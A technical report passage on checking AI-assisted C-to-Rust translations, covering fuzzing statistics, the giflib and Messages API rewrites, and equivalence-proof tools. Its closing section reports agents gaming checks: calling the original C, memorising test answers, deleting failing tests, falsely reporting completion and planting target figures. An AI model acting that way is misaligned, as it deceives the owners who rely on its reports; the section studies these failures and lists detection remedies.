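If the two programs agree on 1,000 inputs without a mismatch, the mismatch rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, such a run would happen at most 5% of the time. Halving the bound takes twice as many inputs. After any repair, the count has to start again on new inputs.

The bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the test inputs, and this matters most for security. Suppose a file contains a four-byte length, and the Rust gives a wrong answer only when that length is exactly 2,147,483,648, the first value too large for a signed 32-bit number. If the harness picks lengths at random, the mismatch rate is about one in 4.3 billion, so a million runs have a 0.02% chance of finding the fault. Sampling real files wouldn't help, since hardly any contain that length. But an attacker who reads the source code can send it, and then the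 mismatch rate is 100%. Only a proof or a test of every possible length would rule out such a fault.

Steered fuzzing is better at finding rare cases, but the 3/n bound doesn't apply to it. The fuzzer creates each input by changing an earlier one, so the inputs aren't independent. A thousand GIFs that differ only in a text comment all run nearly the same code, so if the two programs agree on all of them, that is little more evidence than agreement on one. The fuzzer also adjusts how it generates inputs based on earlier results, so the inputs don't come from a fixed distribution with a single mismatch rate *p*.

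After one translation error was fixed, Klaus's fuzzer found no mismatches in 54,019 runs. The fuzzer steered the inputs, so the formula's bound of about one in 18,000 doesn't apply. Coverage is more informative, with the runs reaching 93% of edges, the possible jumps from one stretch of code to the next. The other 7% remain untested, and as the `fee` example showed, a run can reach a line without trying the value on which the programs differ.

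Some papers limit fuzzing by time instead of by number of runs. In *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, a translation passes if the fuzzer finds no counterexample before a fixed timeout. A fast function may get millions of runs in that time and a slow one only thousands, so two passes can represent very different amounts of evidence.

An owner can get both kinds of evidence by fuzzing first, fixing the faults it finds, and then testing on a fresh random sample of realistic inputs. The sample supports a claim about ordinary use. The fuzzing gives some protection against failures on unusual inputs, though nobody can express that protection as a rate.

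### Google's replacement of giflib

Google used real files and fuzzing together when it replaced giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images. It rewrote the library to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. An image decoder is an obvious candidate because it processes untrusted files, and giflib also had a history of such flaws. *giflib proto fuzzer* (2019), which describes an earlier attempt to fuzz the library, mentions a buffer overflow found in 2016 in one of giflib's companion tools.

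The journalist 何 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* that two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave Google's Gemini model about 3,000 lines of C and asked for Rust that kept the C interface. The first version needed corrections by hand. The model had trouble with who owns the memory behind a pointer and how long that memory stays valid, particularly where Rust and C call each other. Gemini then repaired the code over several rounds while differential testing compared it with the original C.

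The engineers ran the decoder on more than 30 million real GIFs to make sure that the images matched bit for bit. They also fuzzed it for six days, completing 200 million runs. The fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C. The decompression code mishandled an edge case, and an earlier patch to giflib had introduced a write past the end of a block of memory.

An ordinary fuzzer detects only crashes, so it would probably have missed the decompression fault if the fault didn't cause one. A differential fuzzer also detects when the two decoders produce different images. Fuzzing a library once isn't enough, because any later change can add bugs, as the faulty patch did.

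If the 30 million GIFs were a random sample of what Google decodes, and all of them matched without any further repair, the 3/n formula would put the mismatch rate below one in 10 million. Both conditions are doubtful. Many GIFs come from the same few programs and so tend to exercise the same code. If the files came in groups of 30 near-copies, the sample would be equivalent to about a million independent files, and the bound would rise to three in a million. Any files that guided Gemini's repairs also count as supplied tests. Even so, the evidence that the two programs match on everyday GIFs is very strong compared with what most translators offer.

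Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write, and it received the public number CVE-2026-26740. Google's production systems were not affected because Google had replaced the C in them by then. The Rust runs about as fast as the C. Google also removed the sandboxes, the operating-system barriers that had isolated image decoding, and this shortened the slowest requests.

Without the sandboxes, security depends more on the translation. The C interface needs some unsafe code, and Gemini made mistakes in that part. A sandbox can also limit harm from faults that aren't memory errors, such as an image using up all available memory. Removing the sandboxes may still be right for a 3,000-line library that people have reviewed and tested so heavily, but doing the same for a larger translation with less evidence behind it would be risky.

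### Comparing on live requests

The users of a system already in use supply the most realistic inputs. In live comparison, the old system answers each request, and the new one receives a copy. The harness compares the two answers and records any difference, while the user sees only the old system's answer. Scientist, an open-source library from GitHub, does this within a single program by running the old and new versions of a piece of code and returning the old result.

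The method also works for a C library. A web service could decode each image with both the C and Rust versions of giflib, use the C result and log any mismatch. But the vulnerable C code stays in use during the comparison, and the service has to decode each image twice.

When a request changes something, running it on both systems can repeat the change. For example, a customer may pay twice for one order. The new system therefore has to work on a copy of the data or with its outside effects switched off, which leaves those effects untested until it takes over. Testers usually move users to the new system gradually, starting with a small share.

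Live requests suit the 3/n formula better than fuzzed inputs because they are what users actually send. A service with a million requests a day would need about a month without mismatches to support a bound of one mismatch in 10 million requests. The requests still aren't fully independent, since one customer's script may send the same kind of request thousands of times. A month of requests may also include no leap day, year-end accounts or attack.

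Anthropic's translation of its Messages API, the service for reaching Claude, shows how long this kind of checking can take. The original was in Python rather than C. Ordinary Python code is already memory-safe, and Anthropic switched to Rust for speed. According to the company, traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Rust would need much less computing per request.

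TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that Claude spent a week on the first version, and that making it ready for customers took months of testing and human review. Anthropic used the existing API to check the new one, and teams of Claude agents tracked down and fixed the differences. The finished service uses about 70% less processor time per request.

Anthropic attributes the delay to users of a live system relying on quirks that no test suite covers, which makes the code harder to verify than to write. The company is describing its own product, but its explanation is convincing because it admits that the model's impressive week of work was the smaller part of the job.

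Some of the difficulty is specific to this service, because a language model may answer the same prompt in different words each time. Anyone comparing two versions of such an API has to give both the same model output or ignore the wording and compare the rest of the reply. C programs are often more repeatable, but they have undefined behaviour, which Python code mostly avoids.

Programs that run on users' own machines are harder to compare live, because the developers don't see the inputs. One example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of its translation into Rust, from Zig rather than C (Bun, 2026). Willison (2026) noted in July that the Rust version already appeared to be running on millions of devices. Use on that scale would soon expose frequent crashes, but it is weaker evidence about wrong answers, because users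 who have only the new version may not notice when its results differ from the old one's.

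## Proving that the two programs agree

Suppose a C program checks whether a counter can still go up by one:

```c
bool can_grow(uint32_t x) { return x + 1 > x; }
```

An unsigned 32-bit number in C wraps round to 0 after its largest value, 4,294,967,295, so the function returns false at that value and true everywhere else. A translator might wrongly simplify it to a Rust function that always returns true. The mistake is easy to make because the same simplification is valid for signed numbers, whose overflow is undefined in C.

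The Rust function is wrong on one of its 2³² possible inputs, so a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of finding the fault. A tester could instead try all 4.3 billion inputs, which would take a computer seconds. But a function of two 32-bit numbers has 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years, whereas a proof can cover them all without running any tests.

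### Asking a solver for a disagreement

A solver such as Z3 looks for values that make a set of formulas true. To compare the two functions, a tester asks it for an input on which their results differ:

```
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))                        ; any 32-bit number
(define-fun c () Bool (bvugt (bvadd x #x00000001) x))  ; x + 1 > x, wrapping
(define-fun rust () Bool true)                         ; always true
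(assert (distinct c rust))                             ; the results differ
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The solver returns `sat`, meaning that such an input exists, and gives it as `#xffffffff`, the largest value. The Rust result is always true, so the two programs differ only if the C result is false, which means that x + 1 must not exceed x. This happens only if the addition carries out of the top bit, which requires all 32 bits of x to be 1. The solver finds this value by treating each bit as an unknown and ruling out combinations, rather than by counting upwards.

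If the tester replaces `true` with the formula for `x.wrapping_add(1) > x`, the solver returns `unsat`, which means that none of the 4.3 billion possible inputs makes the results differ. If the solver runs out of time, the tester still doesn't know whether the functions agree.

*Heimdall* applies this method to whole eBPF programs, which run inside the Linux kernel. The C and the Rust both compile to eBPF bytecode. Heimdall executes that bytecode with symbols in place of inputs, which yields formulas for the return value, the stored tables and the output events. It then uses Z3 to check whether any of these can differ between the two programs. Of 115 translations, it proved 109 equivalent on the safe paths that its contract covers and three more in part. The last three were too complex to finish. The success rate is high partly because the kernel accepts only programs with bounded running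 time.

When Z3 finds a difference, a language model judges whether the translation or the C is wrong. A wrong judgement can waste effort, but it can't lead to a bad translation being certified, because only an `unsat` result counts as proof. The comparisons exposed nine bugs in the C programs, and the developers have fixed eight. In Katran, Meta's load balancer, someone had typed `=` instead of `==`, so the program overwrote a protocol number that it should only have compared.

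### Relating C memory to Rust values

`can_grow` takes a number and returns true or false, so it is obvious what "the same result" means. Arrays are harder because the two languages store them differently. These functions add `k` to every item:

```c
void add_all(uint32_t *a, size_t n, uint32_t k) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] += k;
}
```

```rust
fn add_all(v: &mut Vec<u32>, k: u32) {
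    for x in v.iter_mut() { *x = x.wrapping_add(k); }
}
```

The C function receives an address and a count. A Rust vector is a small record that holds the address of a buffer, the buffer's capacity and the number of items in use. Comparing the two byte by byte would be pointless, so the prover defines a relation between them. The C array and the Rust vector are related through a list L if:

- `n` and the vector's length both equal the length of L;
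- C memory holds L[i] at address a + 4i, for every position i;
- the vector's buffer, at some address d, holds L[i] at d + 4i.

The addresses a and d can differ, and the capacity doesn't matter. The proof then follows both programs from start to finish.

1. Both start with memory related through the same list L, and with the same `k`.
2. The prover claims that after i passes through the loop, the two are related through a list in which the first i items have had `k` added and the rest are unchanged. This is true at the start, when i is 0.
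3. In the next pass, both programs read the same number, add `k` with wrapping and write the result back. The claim therefore still holds after i + 1 passes.
4. The C loop stops after `n` passes and the Rust loop at the end of the vector. These are the same number, so both stop together.
5. The final array and vector are related through the same list, so the callers see the same result.

Step 3 works for any i, so the proof covers arrays of every length. If a faulty Rust translation used a plain `*x += k`, a debug build would panic whenever the sum overflowed, so Step 3 would fail. The failed proof would lead to a counterexample, such as a list containing only 4,294,967,295, with `k` equal to 1.

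Kim and colleagues build their proofs this way and define similar relations for strings, structures, two-dimensional tables and files. They describe library calls by their effects. In their main example, the C sorting function takes the address of the first item and the address just past the last one, while Rust's takes an address and a length. The proof describes both calls as putting the list in order, so it doesn't have to follow the steps of either sorting algorithm.

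### Memory safety, panics and equivalence

A proof about a translation may concern memory safety, the absence of panics, or equivalence, and none of these guarantees the other two. Take a C function that returns the last item of an array, or 0 if the array is empty:

```c
uint32_t last(const uint32_t *a, size_t n) {
    return n == 0 ? 0 : a[n - 1];
}
```

| Body of the Rust function | Memory-safe for any caller | No panic on valid input | Equivalent |
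|---|---|---|---|
| `v[v.len() - 1]` | yes | no | no |
| `v.first().copied().unwrap_or(0)` | yes | yes | no |
| `if n == 0 { 0 } else { *a.add(n - 1) }` | no | yes | yes |
| `v.last().copied().unwrap_or(0)` | yes | yes | yes |

The first version panics on an empty array. The second never panics but returns the wrong item. The third uses a raw pointer and agrees with the C on every valid input, but a caller that passes the wrong length can make it read memory outside the array. Only the last version has all three properties.

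For safe Rust, the compiler already guarantees memory safety. Freedom from panics matters most for a service that must not stop. A proof that the Rust is equivalent to the C rules out panics only on inputs for which the C has a defined result and doesn't itself abort. An owner who reads that a translation is "verified" therefore needs to know which property the proof covers.

### Kani, VERT and loop bounds

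Kani is a model checker for Rust. It runs a program on symbolic inputs and uses a solver to look for a violation of a stated property, such as two functions returning equal results. Kani can't determine in advance how often a loop will run, so it copies the loop's body up to a limit the user sets. With a limit of 14, it would accept a version of `add_all` that skipped the fifteenth item.

Kani can also check that no loop goes past the limit. If that check succeeds, Kani has not skipped any iterations because of the limit. For `add_all`, however, the check succeeds only if the test harness restricts the array to 14 items, and then the proof covers only arrays of that size.

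Kani compares Rust with Rust, so a C program needs a Rust stand-in. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) produces one in two steps. A compiler turns the C into WebAssembly, a low-level code designed for web browsers, and a tool called rWasm turns the WebAssembly into Rust. The result is unreadable, but it behaves like the C if both tools are correct. A language model separately writes a readable translation, and VERT compares it with the stand-in in three stages: random tests, a bounded check with Kani, and a full check that includes the test on loop limits. Each stage has a time limit of 120 seconds. After a failure, VERT gives the model the counterexample and asks for a new translation.

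Yang and colleagues tried this on 1,394 programs in C, C++ and Go, mostly solutions to programming competitions. With Claude 2, a model from 2023, 42% of the programs passed the bounded check. Only 43 passed the full check, including 15 of the 520 C programs. Most of these programs are tiny, and the C ones average about 13 lines. VERT succeeded on code that relied heavily on pointers only when the program had fewer than 36 lines.

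Even VERT's full check has limits. It tests vectors only up to the length that appears in one sample call, so it can't detect a fault that needs a longer vector. It also lets the user restrict text to ASCII, because Rust strings may contain characters that crash the WebAssembly version for reasons unrelated to whether the translation is correct.

### RustAssure and symbolic results

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) examines larger C projects, five in all, of 287 to 3,039 lines. The tool runs each C function and its Rust translation in KLEE, a symbolic execution engine, and compares the resulting formulas. For example, one function converts capital letters to lower case. For 40 rare characters with consecutive codes, both versions return `cp + 40`, where `cp` is the character's code, so one formula covers all 40.

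GPT-4o, the best of the four models tested with RustAssure, produced Rust that compiled for 158 of 176 functions. In those functions, 72% of the compared output values had the same formula in C and Rust. Some of the mismatches were not errors, because RustAssure compares the shapes of the formulas instead of using a solver to check whether they are equal, so it counts `x + x` and `2 * x` as different.

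A matching formula is good evidence but usually not proof. RustAssure gives Rust slices a fixed length of 100 items and stops after 180 minutes, even if it has not explored every path. It also replaces calls to other functions with arbitrary values.

The method is better seen as a way to find bugs. It found 12 distinct ones, not counting trivial errors such as empty functions. One was in a UTF-8 decoder. The byte C2 starts a two-byte character, but the byte 41 can't complete it. When given C2 followed by 41, both functions report an error, but the C function stores the original byte, C2, while the Rust function stores 02, a half-decoded value. The project's tests passed because they checked the error code but not the stored byte. On the two libraries that Bai and Palit checked by hand, more than 85% of the differences that RustAssure reported were real errors.

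### Proving the translator instead

Heimdall, VERT and RustAssure check one translation at a time. A proof that a translator's rules always preserve behaviour would cover every translation it produced, with no need for further checking. Such a proof is possible in principle for a tool with fixed rules, but Kim and colleagues report that nobody has formally verified an existing C-to-Rust translator.

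*Scylla* is a promising candidate for such a proof because it accepts only a subset of C. It first converts the program to a smaller language, Mini-C, which makes hidden steps such as number conversions explicit. Mini-C has no `goto` and no untyped pointers, so a proof would have fewer cases to cover. Fromherz and Protzenko have written out the translation's rules in mathematical notation. They have not proved that the rules preserve the program's behaviour, but they hope to produce a machine-checked proof later.

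Their largest example is about 14,000 lines of C from the cryptographic library HACL*. HACL*'s developers wrote it in F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, and generated the C from that source. The C therefore comes with a proof that it is memory-safe and computes the right results. To prepare the library for Rust, Fromherz and Protzenko changed about 4.5% of the F* source, repaired the proofs and regenerated the C, which Scylla then translated. The Rust compiler confirms memory safety, but the evidence that the Rust computes the same results as the verified C comes only from tests.

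The translation also accepts fewer calls than the original. The C encryption function lets a caller use the same buffer for the plain text and the encrypted text, but safe Rust's borrowing rules forbid this. Even a perfect proof for Scylla would have to exclude such calls.

### Contracts in Verus and Aeneas

Verus takes a different approach, in which a developer writes a contract for each Rust function and a solver checks that the code meets it. A contract for `can_grow` might look like this:

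```rust
fn can_grow(x: u32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures result == (x < u32::MAX)
{
    x != u32::MAX
}
```

The `ensures` line states what must be true when the function returns, and a `requires` line can restrict the inputs. Verus turns the code and the contract into formulas for Z3, a solver that often needs hints to handle loops. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains that the developer supplies these hints, such as a claim that holds on every pass through the loop.

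*VerusEval* (2026) stresses that Verus proves only that the code meets the contract in the same file. If the contract were `ensures result || !result`, Verus would accept the faulty function that always returns true. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes subtler cases from a study of agents using Verus. `assume` statements, which make the verifier accept a claim without proof, hid the weakness of some contracts. Verus also reported some supporting lemmas as verified even though they relied on unverified functions.

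Aeneas translates safe Rust into mathematical functions in Lean, a proof assistant. According to *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), crashes and endless loops become explicit values in the Lean version. The Rust expression `v[v.len() - 1]`, for example, becomes a function that returns either a number or a failure. Proving that the code never panics means proving that the failure case can't occur.

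Neither tool reads C, so proving equivalence with either one means writing a mathematical description of what the C does, proving that the Rust matches it, and then showing that the C matches it too. HACL* already has a proof for its C code, but most old C code has none. If only tests show that the C matches the description, the argument for equivalence is no stronger than those tests.

Developers have used these tools on substantial systems. *KVerus* (2026) describes a language-model system that wrote 1,387 lines of proof for CortenMM, the memory manager of an operating system written in Rust, and verified 23 functions for the first time. On benchmarks drawn from whole projects, KVerus succeeded on 51% of tasks. *TLA-Verus* (2026) cites Anvil, whose developers used Verus to prove that controllers for the server-management system Kubernetes follow their designs. But these are Rust programs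 with specifications, while a translator usually starts with C code that has no specification or proof.

### Equivalence proofs written by models

R2C2, a tool from Kim and colleagues, needs no separate specification because it compares the two programs directly. It compiles both to LLVM IR, the intermediate code that the usual C and Rust compilers share. One agent pairs up the arguments of the C and Rust functions. Ordinary software then generates the theorem to prove, and a second agent writes the proof for the proof assistant Rocq.

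A small part of Rocq, its kernel, checks every step of the proof. R2C2 also prevents the agent from changing the theorem and rejects any proof with a new axiom or an unproved step. So nobody has to trust the second agent, because an unsound proof fails these checks even if it looks convincing.

Kim and colleagues had GPT-6 Sol translate 519 of VERT's C programs into safe Rust and used GPT-6.1 Sol to write the proofs. They also ran the two older tools on the same translations.

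| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

R2C2's acceptances are also stronger because they cover loops of any length. VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none of the counterexamples was genuine. In 65 of these cases, VERT's harness had passed invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. R2C2's developers ran this comparison themselves, but a checked proof is strong evidence that they were right about those 120 translations.

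Three of R2C2's 26 counterexamples exposed real differences. One involves a C function that stores the length of a string in a 32-bit `int`. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3. The C program copies three characters and continues. The Rust program allocates space based on the same shortened length but loops over the whole string, so it panics. A tester would need a string of more than four gigabytes to see this difference.

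The other 23 were false alarms, 20 of them due to signed overflow. The C source has no defined result on these inputs, but the compiler had already turned it into code that does, and the Rust didn't match that code. R2C2 may therefore reject a correct translation, so a person still has to read each counterexample.

The average proof or counterexample took 23 minutes and cost $2.91. Half took less than 13 minutes and cost less than $1.09, but one program with three nested loops took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. Cheaper models didn't always save money. Kim and colleagues compared four on 21 programs, seven of which they classed as hard:

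| Model writing the proof | Proved, of 21 | Average time, hard programs | Average cost, hard programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20 | 201 minutes | $41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21 | 193 minutes | $27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 150 minutes | $156 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 137 minutes | $61 |

Terra has the lowest price per token, but it cost more than Sol on the hard programs.

At 13 lines per program, the overall average is about $220 per thousand lines of C. That is more than translation cost with ACTOR ($11 per thousand lines) or Reboot ($70), though the three figures come from different programs. It is still cheap enough to try on a small, critical function. Kim and colleagues give no figure for a person doing the same proofs, so the saving can't be calculated. The price also excludes the work of modeling library functions. R2C2 needs a model of every library function that a program calls,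 and it has 103 so far, including LLVM's built-in operations.

The largest program for which they proved that the two versions agree is QOI, an image compression library of 312 lines. The proof took 12.6 hours for reading images and 7.0 hours for writing them. Per line, that is about twice as long as for the small programs, which is encouraging if the trend holds for larger programs. But the libgit2 program that IDEAS translated is about 360 times as long as QOI, and nobody has shown that the method works on anything close to that size.

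Programs with several threads add another difficulty because the threads' steps can interleave. Two threads of ten steps each can run in 184,756 orders. Galois is building a tool called CLEAR for this problem under TRACTOR, with Immunant, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Pennsylvania. It uses Vellvm, the mathematical description of LLVM IR that R2C2 also adapts. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR*, which gives no results yet, describes the tool both as a testing tool that compares records of program runs and as one that formally verifies equivalence. CLEAR's value will depend on whether the finished tool can prove equivalence for every order or only compare the runs that someone recorded.

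### What a checked proof can miss

A proof checker confirms that the argument supports the theorem, but the theorem may not express what the owner wanted. In Lean, an agent that can edit the theorem might exploit this by weakening it. The agent might also add a convenient axiom or leave a gap marked `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* describes a system that freezes the theorem, rejects `sorry` and allows only listed axioms. These safeguards are much like those in R2C2.

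R2C2's first agent needs more scrutiny than the second, because the way it pairs the arguments becomes part of the theorem. Suppose a tool like this checked a Rust version of `transfer` that moved money in the wrong direction. If the agent paired the C argument `from` with the Rust argument `to`, the two mistakes would cancel out, and Rocq would accept a valid proof even though the translation was wrong. A person can check the pairing in a minute, and doing so is far easier than reading the proof.

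The theorem also covers only certain inputs. The owner may exclude some on purpose, such as empty lists. The way the tool sets up memory excludes others. R2C2 allocates each argument separately, so its proof doesn't cover a C caller that passes the same array as two arguments. If a program makes such calls, someone has to handle them another way.

Library models are another weak point. The two remaining real differences that Kim and colleagues found both arise when memory runs out: C's `calloc` returns a null pointer, while Rust's `vec!` panics. If the model assumed that allocation always succeeds, R2C2 could prove both translations correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that some owners may prefer this assumption, since such failures are rare. It is reasonable for a desktop program but risky for a controller with little memory. Their file model, used for QOI, leaves out C's buffering, so the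 proof can't detect a fault that depends on it.

A proof about LLVM IR applies to the source code and the finished program only if the compilers are correct. *Alive2 Part 1*, by Lopes and Regehr, describes a tool that checks compilers in a similar way. It takes a function before and after optimisation and either proves that the change was allowed or gives an input that shows it wasn't. The proof also depends on the build settings. In the compiled Rust that Kim and colleagues show, an addition that overflows wraps round, as in a release build, so the proof wouldn't apply to a debug build. An owner with a complete proof should still run the tests on the program that users will receive, because they exercise the real compiler, settings and libraries.

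## When an agent passes the checks without doing the task

Few translations come with a proof, so most owners rely on tests and on the agent's own report. Both can look good even when the agent has translated nothing. For example, the `fee` function charges 5 for amounts above 100 and 1 otherwise, and the supplied tests might use 50 and 150.

| Rust version | Supplied tests (50 and 150) | Hidden tests (100 and 200) |
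|---|---|---|
| Uses `>=` instead of `>` | both pass | 100 fails |
| Always returns 1, but the agent reports success | 150 fails | 200 fails |
| Returns 5 for exactly 150 and 1 for everything else | both pass | 200 fails |
| Calls the original C function | both pass | both pass |

The `>=` is an honest mistake. The function that always returns 1 comes with a false report of completion, which anyone can detect by rerunning the supplied tests. The other two versions are shortcuts, meaning they pass the check without doing the work it is supposed to measure.

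The mistake and the two shortcuts all pass every supplied test. Hidden tests expose the mistake and the memorised answer, but no number of tests will expose the version that calls the C code, because its output comes from the C program. To catch it, someone has to look at how the program produces its output.

### Reboot's fault table

Wang and colleagues designed Reboot on the assumption that an agent's report may be wrong. After each attempt, a worker agent reports one of five statuses. Their fault table compares these with what is actually true:

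| Agent's report | When the report is right | When it is wrong | Reboot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The bug needs major restructuring | The agent is unwilling to work | Suggest a next step |
| More work needed | More tests pass on each attempt | The agent retries without meaningful change | Continue, or suggest a next step |
| Done | Tests pass and the code review is clean | Tests fail or are missing | Validate, and return the work if the claim is wrong |
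| Infeasible | Safe Rust has no equivalent, or a test is wrong | An alternative exists | Ask for outside help |
| Error | The agent crashed, hung or gave malformed output | | Resume, restart or ask for help |

Reboot also treats endlessly repeating any status as a fault. The table leaves out motive, which is sensible because the system has to respond to a false "done" the same way whatever caused it.

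These false claims differ widely in the logs. One agent working on awk reported success with 134 of 191 tests passing, and one working on wren did so with 100 of 107. Both seem to have reported the figures openly and used a looser standard of success, and Wang and colleagues classed the two cases as unclear instructions rather than misbehaviour. On gnu-bc, by contrast, an agent claimed to have improved test coverage, but coverage was unchanged when measured again. On picoc, a worker kept reporting completion after the reviewer had pointed out that unsafe code remained.

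A validator on mujs, whose job was to keep the Rust tests matching the C tests, removed 21 tests. It claimed that they needed features the program didn't support yet. The claim was wrong, because the C version at that stage had the same tests, and a person told the validator to correct its work. The validator may have misunderstood, but removing failing tests raises the pass rate without improving the program.

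The clearest shortcut came in the first attempt to translate pocketpy all at once, when the translator agent ran the original C program instead of translating it. Reboot caught this and the agents began a real translation, but they gave up with 11 of 83 supplied tests passing. In the other attempt at the same task, a managing agent also narrowed the scope of validation. A second agent's approval is therefore not independent evidence if both agents are struggling with the same task.

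Agents also report problems when they could have hidden them. During the feature-by-feature translation of pocketpy, a worker found what looked like a wrong variable name in a test. It wasn't allowed to edit tests, so it reported the problem, and a person had the validator compare the line with the C version.

### Ports that still contain the old program

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) found the same shortcut on a larger scale in *SWE Refactor Bench*. They had eight models move 20 software projects to a new language, framework, platform or build system, using 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort for a total of 520 runs. A language model then compared the old and new source code to judge whether the new technology had really replaced the old.

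In 30 runs, the submission passed every fixed test but failed this audit. Typical failures include an exact copy of a C file under a different suffix, and Rust functions that only call the original C. Hong and colleagues point out that more tests wouldn't help, because they recorded the expected results from the original program, so that program always scores 100%.

The 30 runs are only 6% of the total, but just 118 runs passed every fixed test, so about a quarter of the perfect scores came from projects that failed the audit. The one-in-four figure is the relevant one for an owner looking at a perfect score. The table adds up each model's runs across all its reasoning settings.

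| Model | Runs | Passed every fixed test | Of these, failed the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 45 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 120 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 120 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are too small to rank the models, but a perfect score from GPT-5.6 Luna was clearly weaker evidence than one from Claude Opus 5.

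It would be unfair to call all 30 runs cheating. In five of them, the agent translated cmark, a C library for Markdown text, into Rust that follows the C statement by statement and keeps its manual memory management. These submissions failed only one of the eight audit criteria, which was whether the Rust is the real implementation. An outside researcher who applied the same criteria agreed with the audit on 25 of the 26 cmark runs, so the judging model's verdicts weren't erratic. Whether the criterion is right depends on what the code's owner wants. C2Rust's output also follows the C closely and may satisfy an owner who wants byte-identical behaviour, but one who wants idiomatic, safe code would rightly reject all five translations.

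Honest failure was also far more common. In 252 runs, the agent completed the migration but broke some of the program's behaviour.

### Stubs and tests that cannot fail

A stub satisfies the compiler and the ban on unsafe code, as IDEAS's translation of libgit2 showed. The agent may have meant it as a placeholder and never come back to it. The agent makes a false report if it then calls the translation complete, and takes a shortcut if the stub returns exactly what a test checks for.

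Tests can be empty too. A simplified example shows how IDEAS's conversions between C and Rust structures could do nothing and still pass their test, the risk that Arvinte and Cornelius warn about:

```rust
fn c_to_rust(_c: &CBlock) -> Block { Block { storage: [0; 8] } }
fn rust_to_c(_r: &Block) -> CBlock { CBlock { storage: [0; 8] } }

#[test]
fn round_trip() {
    let original = CBlock { storage: [0; 8] };
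    let back = rust_to_c(&c_to_rust(&original));
    assert_eq!(back.storage, original.storage);
}
```

Both functions ignore their input and return eight zeros. The test passes because the original also holds eight zeros. In Arvinte and Cornelius's example, the test fills one block with the numbers 1 to 8 and a linked block with 9 to 16, so these empty conversions would fail it. An owner can check any such test by replacing the conversions with empty ones and confirming that the test fails.

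### Memorised answers and missing tests

An agent can also pass tests by storing the expected answers. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents written specifications for 30 programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, with visible tests for single features. Hidden tests combined those features. For a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that recognised each visible test program and printed an answer worked out beforehand with an existing compiler. The code passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

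The software around the agent was also to blame. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software kept whichever version scored highest on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table of answers. A translation system that keeps the version with the most passing tests could discard a real translation in the same way.

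Deleting whatever fails is a cruder way to raise a score. *FreshBrew* (2025) covers moving Java projects to a newer version of Java, where an agent could remove a failing test or a whole module that won't build. In an audit of 50 attempts, legitimate changes lowered test coverage by less than 2.5 percentage points, and every drop of more than 5 points came from gaming the tests. Many cases of gaming caused smaller drops, so steady coverage doesn't rule out gaming. A large drop doesn't always prove cheating either. On mujs, coverage fell by more than 18% while Reboot's agents simplified the C, because a worker had left in a lot of code that no longer had a purpose.

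When a check looks only for a single number, an agent can write down the expected number without computing it. In *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), agents moved machine-learning projects from PyTorch to JAX, another software library, and from graphics processors to Google's TPU chips. Each port had to reproduce a result from the original project. One agent wrote the published figure into its results file alongside its own result, and another tested its model on the data it had trained on.

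### Traces and remedies

Each of these shortcuts leaves a trace, and most of the remedies are simple.

| Shortcut | Check it satisfies | Trace | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running or calling the original C | Any comparison of outputs | C files in the build, foreign calls, a second program starting | Remove the C from the final test environment |
| Copying the C under a new name | Any comparison of outputs | Files nearly identical to the original | Compare the files, and build with Rust tools only |
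| Storing the expected answers | Supplied tests | Test inputs or outputs in the source | Have a separate party run hidden tests |
| Leaving stubs | Compilation and the ban on unsafe code | `todo!()`, `unimplemented!()` or bodies that only return a constant | Search for stubs, then test those functions |
| Removing or weakening tests | The pass rate | Fewer tests, or lower coverage | Compare test counts and names, and lock the test files |
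| Writing a test that always passes | The agent's own tests | It still passes when the code under test is empty | Empty the function and rerun the test |
| Writing down the target figure | A required score | A figure that the program's logs don't support | Recompute it from the raw output |

Removing the C code is the most effective of these remedies, and it takes little work. The owner runs the C program and records its outputs, then tests the Rust version on a clean machine without the C source or the compiled C program. A Rust version that depends on the C code will fail to build or fail while running. For differential testing, which needs both programs, the C program can run on a separate machine.

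A ban on unsafe code stops Rust from calling a C function directly, but safe Rust can still start another program and pass on its output. A search for foreign calls should look for calls from Rust into the old C code and ignore functions that C can call, since a drop-in library must contain those.

A search for stubs can also flag functions that properly return a constant and miss stubs longer than one line, so someone still has to test or read the functions it finds. It would also miss the TRACTOR wrapper that bypassed the safe function. Finding that kind of fault requires following the calls from the interface to the code that does the work.

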